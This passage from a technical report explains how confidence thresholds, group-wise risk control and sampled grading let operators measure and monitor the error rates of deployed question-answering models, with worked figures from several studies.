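Raising the threshold can widen such a gap. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five data sets in which a misleading clue helps the model in most cases. In chest X-rays, for instance, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

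Withholding more answers raised average accuracy on all five data sets. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The worst group's error rate went from one and a half times the other group's to five times. On CelebA, a set of photographs sorted by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell because the model was more often wrong there when it was more confident.

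Jones and colleagues explain this by counting confidence as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If those values follow a bell curve within a group, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below. With a standard deviation of 1, for example, withholding every answer with confidence below 1 raises accuracy from 69% to 82% in one group but lowers it from 31% to 18% in another. When the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, which requires group labels, withholding answers improved accuracy in all the groups.

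A change in the mix of groups can also push a model over an overall limit. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded its 10% limit in 47% of trials, and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. These tests defined difficulty by each model's own confidence; when they used another model's confidence instead, the figures were 31% and 36%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, both models exceeded the limit in 2% of trials or fewer under either definition.

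Their full method, HG-CRC, arranges groups in a tree, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within a subject. It sets a threshold for each group and divides the acceptable failure probability among them. The system releases an answer that passes the threshold for its smallest group or, failing that, for a larger group that contains it. The method never exceeded the ceiling with Qwen or Llama in 500 trials without a change of mix, but it cost a lot of coverage:

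| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, HG-CRC | Risk, one threshold | Risk, HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

Dividing the failure probability accounted for 11 of the 37 points that Qwen lost. The guarantee is weaker than the paper states, because the method tests 100 thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number tested. The evidence also covers only difficulty levels, because the ARC questions had no subject labels. MMLU-Pro does have them, but the models withheld nearly all their answers on it.

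Small groups are hard to cover because each one needs many answers. Under a 2% error ceiling, 149 error-free answers protect a single threshold, but ten groups need 263 each to have the same protection together.

### Errors that nobody flagged

Calculating a catch rate requires counting all the wrong answers, including those the system released. Grading only the flagged answers is easier, since reviewers read them anyway, but it misses the wrong answers that were released.

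*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how often a model is right when it flags another model's claims as wrong. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart-disease guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then split the answers into separate claims, checked each against passages from the guidelines and flagged those it judged wrong. The researchers ran this check three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, and audited all 606 flags. Only 284 were real errors, while 235 were correct claims that the checker had misjudged and the rest matched a different source or another edition of the guidelines.

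Many of the 284 were repeats, which left 59 distinct errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of them. All the runs together caught 100%, but that is because the list contained only errors that at least one run had caught.

To look for missed errors, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. They came from a sample of 300, of which a stronger model had disputed 11. The doctor read all 11 and found three wrong, then found two wrong among 89 of the other 289. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

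(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across all 14,274 accepted claims, that is about 452 missed errors, compared with 284 caught. The implied catch rate is about 39%, though the interval allows anything from 23% to 75%.

### A monitoring routine

An operator can make the same kind of estimate every month by grading random samples of both released and flagged answers. Suppose detector A handles 10,000 questions, releasing 7,000 answers and flagging 3,000. Graders find nine errors in 300 released answers and 60 in 100 flagged ones. Scaled up to all 10,000 answers, that is 210 errors released and 1,800 flagged, so the catch rate is 1,800/2,010, or 90%. The same samples give a keep rate of 85%. The catch rate is imprecise mainly because the released sample contains only nine errors. The true share of errors among released answers could be from 1.4%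 to 5.6%, which puts the catch rate between about 82% and 95%.

If the 300 released answers contained no errors, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/300), so the operator could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of released answers were wrong. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same figure. The bound applies only to released answers as a whole. If five of the 300 were about tax law, the bound for tax law alone would be about 45%.

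Even a good system's released answers will often include an error. When A catches 196 of 200 errors, its selective risk is 0.8%, and a sample of 300 released answers will contain at least one error about 90% of the time. An alarm should therefore go off only when errors reach a number chosen beforehand. With a 2% ceiling on risk, an alarm set at 11 or more errors in 300 answers has a 4% chance of going off if the true risk is exactly 2%. It would detect a rise to 4% about two-thirds of the time, and a rise to 6% about 97% of the time.

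If each monthly check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 40%. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that avoids this buildup. It calculates a lower bound on the average risk since launch, which stays valid however often the operator checks, and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original risk. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses similar tests to monitor many candidate thresholds at once and mark those whose risk exceeds the limit.

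However, an average since launch can be slow to reflect a change in risk. If the risk is 1% for 50 weeks and then 5% for ten, the average reaches only 1.7%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore aims to shorten the delay as well as limit false alarms.

A workable routine would be:

1. **Every day**, record coverage, the distribution of scores and the share of questions on each topic. With 1,000 questions a day, chance alone moves a coverage of 70% outside the range from 66% to 74% on fewer than one day in 100.
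2. **Every month**, grade random samples of released and flagged answers, with extra samples for important groups.
3. **Before changing the model, detector or prompt**, run the old and new versions on the same graded questions, plus some recent ones.
4. **Recalibrate** after any such change, when coverage stays outside its range, or when the monthly sample reaches the alarm number.

Tracking topics matters because confidence scores can miss a change in the mix of questions. Saeed and colleagues compared the labels their models chose in the last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies of those labels. This caught 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of correct labels that monitoring confidence and input text had missed. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, but question topics could serve the same purpose.

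To recalibrate, the operator needs freshly graded answers to current questions, including answers that the old threshold would have flagged. Salem and colleagues tested how many this takes when Llama-3.1-8B moves from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, with a 10% ceiling:

| New graded answers | Coverage, new answers only | Coverage, old and new pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
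| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

Twenty-five new answers can't be enough on their own, because a 10% error ceiling requires at least 29 released answers with no errors. With 100 or more new answers, adding the old ones only lowered coverage. Pooling old and new answers also loses the guarantee, because the old ones come from a different distribution.

Until the new threshold is ready, the operator could tighten the old one, but the thyroid results show that this may not be enough to meet the target. It is safer to send every answer on the affected topic to a reviewer or, if there are too few reviewers, to give no answer.

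Grades also go out of date. An answer that was right when someone graded it can become wrong when a law or a medical guideline changes, so the reference answers in a fixed test set need to be checked before each use. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and some chatbots presented outdated information as current.
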